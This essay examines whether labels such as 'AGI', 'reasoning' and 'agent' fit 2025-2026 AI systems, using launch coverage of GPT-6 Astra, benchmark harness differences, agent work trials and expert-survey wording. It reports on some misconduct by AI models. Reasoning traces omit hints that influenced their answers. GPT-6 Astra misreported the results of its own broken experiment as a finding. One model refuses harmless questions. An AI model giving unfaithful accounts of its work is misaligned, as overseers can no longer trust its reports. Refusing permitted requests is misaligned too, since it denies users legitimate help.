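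Few of the qualifications fit into a title. "Sparks" is a hedge, since a spark is much less than a fire, but it also suggests that more will follow, as "embryo" did in the New York Times's 1958 perceptron story. In May 2023 the same newspaper ran the headline "Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning". The headline attributed the view of one group of Microsoft researchers to the whole company, and it replaced AGI, a term most readers did not know, with the familiar idea of human reasoning. In the article, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University complained that big companies were using the research-paper format for public-relations pitches.

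Restating the claim as "proto-AGI" removes still more of its qualifications. The phrase "could reasonably be viewed as" marks the claim as an opinion, and "incomplete" means that something is missing. "Proto-AGI" implies that a known kind of machine exists and that GPT-4 is one. The prefix also implies that full AGI will develop from GPT-4. Progress since 2023 has made "early" look more reasonable than many critics expected, but the paper's experiments could not have shown that this progress was coming.

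### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters beforehand and made several statements about AGI, some much stronger than others.

Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report by The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he predicted people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about now, and added, "I think it might be about this model." In a firmer statement, reported by The Washington Post and quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified but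 said, "I think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "a new generation of intelligence" and the most intelligent in the world. The post never calls Astra AGI and uses the term only in the names of benchmarks.

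OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, Information Age reports. This does not quite contradict Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", since an executive can think a term is poorly defined and still believe that it fits his company's model. But readers who knew about Altman's remarks would have learned much less from Brockman's than readers who did not.

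The news reports changed Brockman's claim in three ways. First, they changed who made it. In the Axios news article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) explains that Brockman was stating his personal belief, but the headline attributes the claim to OpenAI. The browser-tab title also attributes it to OpenAI but is milder, saying that Astra "may represent AGI". Readers could therefore come away with different claims depending on whether they saw the headline or the tab.

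Some reports also made the claim more certain. In Constantin's headline for The Next Web, Brockman says that AGI "has arrived", which is close to "I think we're there" but much more certain than "it might be about this model". Both of these last two quotations are genuine, so a journalist could choose the stronger one for a headline without misquoting anybody.

The least visible change was to the definition of AGI, which Brockman left vague and reporters supplied. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote for VentureBeat that OpenAI considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, and added the OpenAI Charter's definition, which is about economically valuable work. Constantin added OpenAI's other definition, which is about being generally smarter than humans. The two articles therefore described different achievements, and neither quotes Brockman claiming the one it describes. Adding the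 definitions turned a vague remark into specific claims that nobody had tested, although defining a term is normally good practice.

Other reporters were more careful. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, told readers of Android Authority that OpenAI "isn't officially calling" the model AGI. Siegler had predicted that every headline would use the "AGI era" quotation, but Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, left the label out of the headline and gave the test results. These articles show that reporters could write an accurate headline from the same briefing, though they are too few to show how the press as a whole behaved.

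Four days after the launch, Jensen Huang endorsed the claim in a social media post, writing "AGI has arrived". His company, Nvidia, is a major partner of OpenAI, according to Information Age. He was therefore an interested party, and he offered no new test, though his post could look like a second opinion. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there were surely trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not, but he did not name one and so offered no test either.

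### Two scores on one benchmark

The best evidence offered for the label was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public with no special puzzle experience to learn how many moves a typical person needs.

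ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses features OpenAI built for its own models. The standard harness, which is used for every company's models, carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The other harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long sessions to make room. The higher-scoring run cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

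In the standard harness, the result also depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed, ranging from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the highest. With OpenAI's features on, it never fell below 96.7%, so memory between moves evidently mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

OpenAI's launch post gives Astra's score of 99.9% in its opening paragraph. OpenAI says in a footnote that it used its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The post's table lists the score beside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the footnote covers only Astra. Readers who skip the footnote will probably assume that both models were tested under the same conditions.

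OpenAI had argued for its harness before Astra came out. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done surprisingly badly in the official harness and scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning. Customers who use the model through OpenAI's software can turn on those settings, so the higher score is a fair measure of what the product can do.

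The lower score is more relevant to whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra did not do. ARC Prize now publishes both results, clearly labelled, because it regards them as answers to different questions.

Some of the criticism was also misleading. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is as misleading as the ones it corrects. No model can play the games without some harness, and the same two settings had only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Astra's own ability accounts for most of the gap between that tripled score and its nearly perfect result.

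Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels when run in the harness with OpenAI's features, and ARC Prize called the model a step change. The organisation also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and definite goals and most real situations do not. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". OpenAI's launch post accurately quotes Greg Kamradt, another member of the ARC Prize team, on the 96% figure and on "reaching human parity on the benchmark", but leaves out the disclaimer.

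The benchmark's name adds to the confusion. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to expose the remaining differences between AI and AGI, and passing it removes one reason to deny a model the AGI label. Someone who sees "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" could easily think the model is 99.9% of the way to AGI.

### The rest of the results

OpenAI's launch post includes dozens of other scores. This selection compares Astra with the best result in the post for another company's model.

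| Test | Astra | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's harness for Astra | 99.9% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4: research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.0: operating a desktop computer | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: work at a command line | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools: expert-level questions | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
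| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: a combined score from many tests | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Astra was clearly among the strongest models in the world, and on some tests it was far ahead. On the combined index, the closest measure of breadth, it was behind Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic already offered. If the "general" in AGI means breadth, Claude Fable 5.1 had at least as good a claim to the label on the day Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The table can't show whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because none of these tests measures how much of the world's paid work a model could take over.

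The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed on launch day. Astra's rate of false statements in one test was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% by 5.20 pm, and later 4.2% again. The FrontierMath score listed for Claude Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78%, and was back at 87.8% two days after the launch. A journalist who copied the figures at the wrong time would have unknowingly published wrong ones, and OpenAI's later correction to the post would not have reached that article's readers.

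Other companies soon caught up on the headline benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100%, though *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it too needed a special setup. If Astra's 99.9% established AGI, these similar scores would mean that three companies had built it within eleven weeks of the launch. Small models released in the same period, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, scored under 3%, so the games had not become easy for every new system.

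### Who gains from the double meaning

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes how several groups benefit when an ambiguous label spreads, even if none of them plans it. Researchers can use a striking term to present their work as new, companies can use it to make a product stand out, and journalists get a story that is easy to tell. In a pitch to investors, the term suggests innovation and potential growth. Once a term appears in papers, journalists have good grounds for treating it as standard, and their headlines then encourage companies and researchers to keep using it.

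The Astra launch fits most of this description. OpenAI had a model to sell, Nvidia benefits from demand for computing power, and news sites had a quotation that would attract readers. Critics and test-makers got attention too. ARC Prize's benchmark became famous largely because its name includes "AGI", and sceptical articles about AGI depend on somebody having claimed it. But the benefits are not guaranteed. Siegler thought the announcement undercut the real technical progress and would feed the public backlash against AI, because people would notice that their lives had not changed overnight.

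LaCroix and colleagues base their main argument on polysemy, the common and usually harmless fact that one word can have several related meanings. They call polysemy strategic when speakers benefit from conveying one meaning while being able to fall back on another. For AI, they coin the term "glosslighting", which means using a technically redefined word so that it calls up its familiar meaning, while keeping the technical definition to fall back on.

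Their first example is "hallucination", which in psychology means a vivid perception of something that isn't there. In AI it means that a model has produced a false statement, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. The familiar meaning suggests a mind that perceives the world and occasionally gets it wrong, and it allows headlines like one they quote, "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans". If someone objects that a language model perceives nothing, its developers can answer that they only meant errors in the output.

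They explain why the retreat works using a distinction from the philosophy of language between what a speaker is officially committed to and what listeners come away believing. Brockman officially said that a feeling was not unreasonable and that a model might qualify, but many listeners came away believing that OpenAI had announced AGI. If asked directly, he could point to what he had said on the record.

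"AGI" doesn't fit the pattern perfectly. LaCroix and colleagues include "general intelligence" in their list of such words, but glosslighting needs a narrow technical meaning to fall back on, and AGI has no agreed one. Brockman's fallback was a "spiritual concept", which is vaguer than the original claim. LaCroix and colleagues also distinguish strategic polysemy from the "empty signifier", a term so open in meaning that different groups can unite behind it. AGI may be closer to that, and Hanna and Bender similarly describe it as a vague signifier. A critic can hold a developer to the technical definition of "hallucination", but has to get the speaker to choose a definition of AGI first.

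LaCroix and colleagues count language as strategic if its misleading effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, whatever the speaker intended. This makes the theory fairer to someone like Brockman, who may sincerely believe that AGI is here and may have hedged because he was unsure. It also makes the theory hard to test, because almost any popular technical term with an everyday meaning counts as strategic. The paper supports its case with well-chosen examples and an account of incentives, but does not measure whether ambiguous terms attract more funding, citations or readers than plain ones would.

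One of their observations does apply to the launch. Denying a claim that uses an established term takes much more explanation than making it. People immediately understand the claim that language models hallucinate, but someone who says they don't must explain which sense of the word they mean. Huang said in three words that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize had to describe two harnesses, give its own definition of AGI and say what its games don't test, all to explain why it wasn't making the same claim.

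## Do "reasoning" and "agent" describe what the systems can do?

"AGI" appears mostly in headlines and interviews, while "reasoning" and "agent" appear on products. These product labels describe how developers built a system, but buyers take them as promises about results. They expect a reasoning model to solve long problems and an agent to complete the jobs they give it. They may also expect the steps a reasoning model writes out to show how it reached its answer.

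### What reasoning training changes

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. If it has to answer a long sum immediately, it can do little computation first. Writing down intermediate steps lets it do more computation before it answers and keep partial results in the text.

Developers train models to use that room through reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, and let it make several attempts. If two of eight attempts reach the right answer, the training makes the model more likely to work as it did in those two. Over many problems, models learn to split up a task, check a result and go back after a mistake. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so an unusual method that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a textbook derivation.

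The extra working helps with some tasks much more than others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on elementary questions at different settings for the amount of hidden working. Turning Google's Gemini 4 Carbon down from high to low cut its score for consistently correct answers from 97.5% to 55.1% on arithmetic and symbol handling, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about pictures. A model's "reasoning" is therefore of little help to someone who wants it to count objects in photographs.

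### The puzzle dispute of 2025

The best-known criticism of the "reasoning" label is a paper from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved river crossings, jumping checkers and stacks of blocks.

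Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest versions, while reasoning models did better on the moderately difficult ones. Both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

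Alex Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The Apple researchers had asked for every move, and a model could reach its output limit before listing them all. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves instead, models wrote one that worked for fifteen disks. Lawsen also pointed out that the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving some of the larger river crossings, which had no solution.

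These objections don't explain every failure. Models also failed a river crossing that can be solved in only 11 moves, which fit on a few lines. But accumulated errors could explain the sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi without the models' thinking being an illusion. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will finish eight disks (255 moves) perfectly in 77% of attempts, ten disks in 36% and twelve disks (4,095 moves) in under 2%. On a graph, this looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally accurate on every move.

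### What the proofs of 2026 settle

Computer-checked proofs now show that these systems can solve problems that take many dependent steps, so puzzles are no longer needed to test this. The 2026 proofs, including the one of the local smoothing conjecture, would have failed the check if any step had been wrong. Kelly and colleagues also mention a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a proof-checking language. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours.

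The evidence about what language models can do changed quickly. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on GPT-6, reports that an OpenAI vice-president announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintained the problem list replied that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, and the announcement was taken down. In August 2026 OpenAI again announced solutions to ten open problems, with a 249-page manuscript and proofs that a computer could check. By then, any conclusion from the 2025 episode that language models only look things up was out of date.

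A system can find a correct proof with thousands of steps, despite the arithmetic of the Hanoi example, because it can make many attempts and use a proof checker to reject the failures. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a correct proof, then 100 independent attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Mathematics needs only one correct proof, so a system can prove a famous conjecture even if most of its attempts are wrong.

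### Whether the written steps show how the model got there

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however the model found it. The mathematical results therefore don't show whether a model's written working accurately records how it produced its answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, but developers still reward right answers in training as they did for these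 models.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues had another model classify the wrong answers. It found 132 cases where a model slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model derived the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Most of these slips came from the smallest models.

The steps clearly help to produce the answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 83.8% of the questions correctly on a single try at the high setting, compared with 55.0% with no hidden working. But the steps may leave out something that also influenced the answer, like the professor in the hint. "Reasoning model" is a fair name for a system that solves problems in steps, but it is inflated if it leads an auditor to accept the written steps as an explanation.

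### What counts as an agent

Companies define "agent" by listing what agents do. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes Google's definition, in which agents "pursue goals and complete tasks" for their users and can reason, plan and remember. IBM's definition includes making decisions, solving problems and acting on outside systems independently of the user. Leach objects that such wording makes software sound like a person.

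The research group METR turns a model into an agent by adding software "that gives it tools and manages the interaction loop", according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit.

The definitions disagree about borderline products. A program that drafts an email and waits for approval would fit Google's definition but arguably not IBM's, because the user still makes the decision. None of the three definitions includes a success rate, so a product that fails at 39 out of 40 jobs can still count as an agent.

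Some products may not meet even these loose definitions. The consultancy Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling "agentic AI" really offered it. It accused the others of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and older automation software. The practice is real, but the figure is a guess. Gartner's announcement did not list the 130 companies or explain how it counted them, and Gartner sells advice to companies choosing between such vendors.

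*The AI Agent Index* (2025), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, documents 67 agent systems using public information and correspondence with developers. Developers were fairly open about how their systems worked, but fewer than one in ten reported a safety evaluation by outsiders. Because the index records what developers disclose, readers can use it to find products with no published evidence behind them, but somebody has to give an agent tasks and check the results to learn whether it works.

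### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations, audio work and web applications. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's, by the standard of what a paying client would accept.

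In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Companies had been selling agents for about a year by then, and the label was badly inflated for this kind of work. Agents usually failed for ordinary reasons, such as amateurish quality and missing or unusable files.

The results improved faster than most critics expected. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Clients who buy the whole product benefit whether the model or the software around it improves, but some of the increase came from the software, since the Center for AI Safety ran its newer models with a stronger harness than the 2025 agents had.

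An agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time can still be worth using if finding its failures costs little. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $10, and the client spends $30 worth of time checking the result. A client who always tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer when it fails, pays an average of $40 + 0.587 × $200, or about $157. At a 2.5% success rate, this approach costs $235, more than hiring the freelancer straight away. If checking costs $90, the client loses money even at a 41.3% success rate, paying an average of about $217.

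The size of the job also affects what a test result shows. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes another test of paid work, GDPval. One of its tasks is to prepare a spreadsheet quotation for a medical equipment customer. Success at that task is good evidence that a system can prepare quotations, but weak evidence that it can produce an architect's drawings. A company could advertise either ability as "economically valuable work".

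### Work at a research institute

In October, the research group Epoch AI tried agents on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, investigating AI data centres and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

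Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have sent back all of their work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. The resulting report was mostly competent but wrong on its main point.

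Newer models still fell short in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did meet the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

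Epoch's test covers a few tasks at one unusual employer, so it is weak evidence about offices in general. Its standard is also stricter than many customers need, because a decent draft is still useful to someone who can edit it. But it directly measures whether someone can hand over a job and use the result without changes, which is what the word "agent" leads buyers to expect.

### One try and every try

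Developers and critics can disagree about both labels for the same model because they focus on different parts of its record. Launch announcements feature a model's best results, while users have to deal with everything it does, including the worst tenth. *Humanity's First Exam* distinguishes a model's best results from its overall performance by asking easy questions repeatedly.

One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front aren't steaming. Each question belongs to a family of four that test the same skill with different details. There are 136 families, or 544 questions, and Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

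This standard is strict. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try score on that question is 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries leave out the wrong answer, so the chance that four tries picked at random are all correct is 33%. Even if the model always answers the other three questions in the family correctly, it scores 33% for the family.

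| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, a small model | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points in the middle column and by 29 points in the last column. Some of its shortfall comes from refusals to answer harmless questions, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures.

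"Reliability" only partly describes what the last column measures. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, a 97.8% success rate would give it a perfect run of 16 in only 70% of families. The actual figure was 92.4%, because the model repeats the same mistakes on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A user can discover a repeated mistake by testing and then avoid it, but a single test will usually miss an error that turns up one time in six.

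Kelly and colleagues also tried questions on several models while writing the exam and chose ones that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday requests. Individual human testers, working without calculators or other tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models. Nobody tested whether these people could give 16 correct answers in a row, and they might well have done worse at that than GPT-6.2 Astra.

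The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), where "jagged" means much better at some tasks than at others. He wrote that the remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors. That may be right for written work, but 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, across all 18 models, were errors in reading a picture, often as simple as a miscount.

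### How small errors add up

Agents chain many steps together, so a small error rate per step can make many jobs fail. If a 20-step job requires every step to be right, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and never corrects its mistakes has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of finishing it.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

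The agent would have to get about 99.85% of steps right to finish 97% of its 20-step jobs. Raising its per-step accuracy from 97% to 99.85% would cut failed jobs from 46% to 3%, though the gain would look trivial on a chart of benchmark scores.

Real agents can do better than this because they notice some of their mistakes. If the 97% agent catches and repairs two-thirds of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 99% and it finishes 82% of the jobs. Programming suits agents partly because failed tests reveal errors. GPT-6 Astra had no such signal when it misread its own experiment at Epoch. Multiplying the rates also gives the wrong answer when steps fail together, for example when an agent misunderstands the instructions at the start.

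METR directly measures how reliably AI agents complete software tasks of different lengths. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take, then runs each agent six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

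A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can differ greatly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary compilation of METR's data, lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR originally announced an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for the same model. Headlines could therefore describe the same system as an agent that can do "five-hour tasks" or as one that can be trusted with half-hour tasks.

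METR warns against several other readings of the number. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and varied on the rest, so a 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task.

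METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects reliable performance to follow the same upward trend as the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about eleven times its 80% horizon, a difference of roughly three and a half doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the long-run rate in METR's original study, agents would do five-hour tasks at 80% reliability about two years after they first did them at 50%. On that view, people who announce an ability early are often right that it is coming but wrong about when anyone can depend on it.

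The best agents have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and since May the group has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. Even so, a week after the launch of GPT-6, Huxiu credited it with horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, although METR had last updated its page in May, before that model existed.

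### Sceptical verdicts that later systems overtook

Critics of both labels have had to revise their claims. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents several of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, and the agent handled the footnotes badly. Ho still gave a 10% chance that an agent would do the whole transfer by the end of 2026, however slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. A failed test reported with a dated forecast is much harder to misuse than a flat statement that AI can't do the job.

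By October, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from its staff test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The agent still couldn't do a researcher's job, but it had become reliable enough at this one part that Epoch's staff now partly automate it.

The video game Slay the Spire provides the clearest case of a verdict that is now only partly true. It requires long chains of strategic decisions, and an agent has to play it by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

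## How far does question wording move expert forecasts?

Anson Ho could put odds on an agent moving an article between websites by a given date because anyone can check whether it has done so. Surveys of experts usually ask about much larger events, such as machines outperforming people at everything, and the answers depend heavily on how the question describes the event. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed researchers from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It randomly assigns respondents to different wordings, so a large gap between the groups' answers comes from the wording.

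### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people with strong views about risk would have less reason to volunteer. AI Impacts then randomly assigned each participant a path through the questions.

Respondents give three estimates for each milestone, using the same format throughout. Half use the fixed-probabilities format, giving the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. The other half use the fixed-years format, giving the probability that the milestone happens within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years.

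Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, turn these answers into a single date in three steps:

1. Fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a rising curve that starts at 0% today and approaches 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set its shape and scale.
2. For each future year, average the probabilities from everyone's curves.
3. Find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

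The method works well for someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-probabilities format. A gamma curve through the last two answers reaches 10% after about five and a half years, close to the person's own answer of five. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve reached 99.98% by then. Such bad fits had little effect on the combined result, which was almost the same when the curves passed through all three points.

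Readers need to take more care with the averaging step. If one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks most respondents to forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and a smaller group to forecast "full automation of labor" (FAOL). It doesn't ask about AGI by name. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines without human help can do each one "better and more cheaply than human workers". In both definitions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

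If jobs consist of tasks, and "every task" includes the tasks of every job, then machines that have reached HLMI can do every job, so FAOL must arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. For any year t, P(FAOL by t) should be at least as high as P(HLMI by t), and the 50% date for FAOL should be no later than the 50% date for HLMI.

The answers went the other way in all three of these surveys:

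| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, researchers put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 24 years away and full automation of labor (FAOL) 93 years away. The probabilities also conflict. The average HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, so the FAOL curve should be at 50% or more by then. But when Adamczewski reran the original method, the FAOL curve didn't reach 20% until 2051.

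Forecasts on the two questions also moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. The HLMI date came one year closer, while the FAOL date moved 28 years further away. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Because the earlier trends differed by question, anyone who quotes "sooner" should say which question it refers to.

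The gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts also appears in the raw answers from 2023, so it is not just a by-product of fitting and averaging curves. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away and of FAOL 70 years away. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, but FAOL only a 10% chance even within 50 years.

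The surveys are good evidence that researchers expect FAOL much later than HLMI, but weak evidence that the gap is 69 years. Respondents in the fixed-years format gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their median answers for FAOL were 0%, 2% and 10%. A gamma curve through the last two figures reaches 50% after about 160 years, more than a century past the last date they were asked about. In Adamczewski's rerun, the average FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Respondents were also polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group's curves gave FAOL almost no chance and another's made it nearly certain, so the FAOL forecast of 2116 is mostly a compromise between the two groups.

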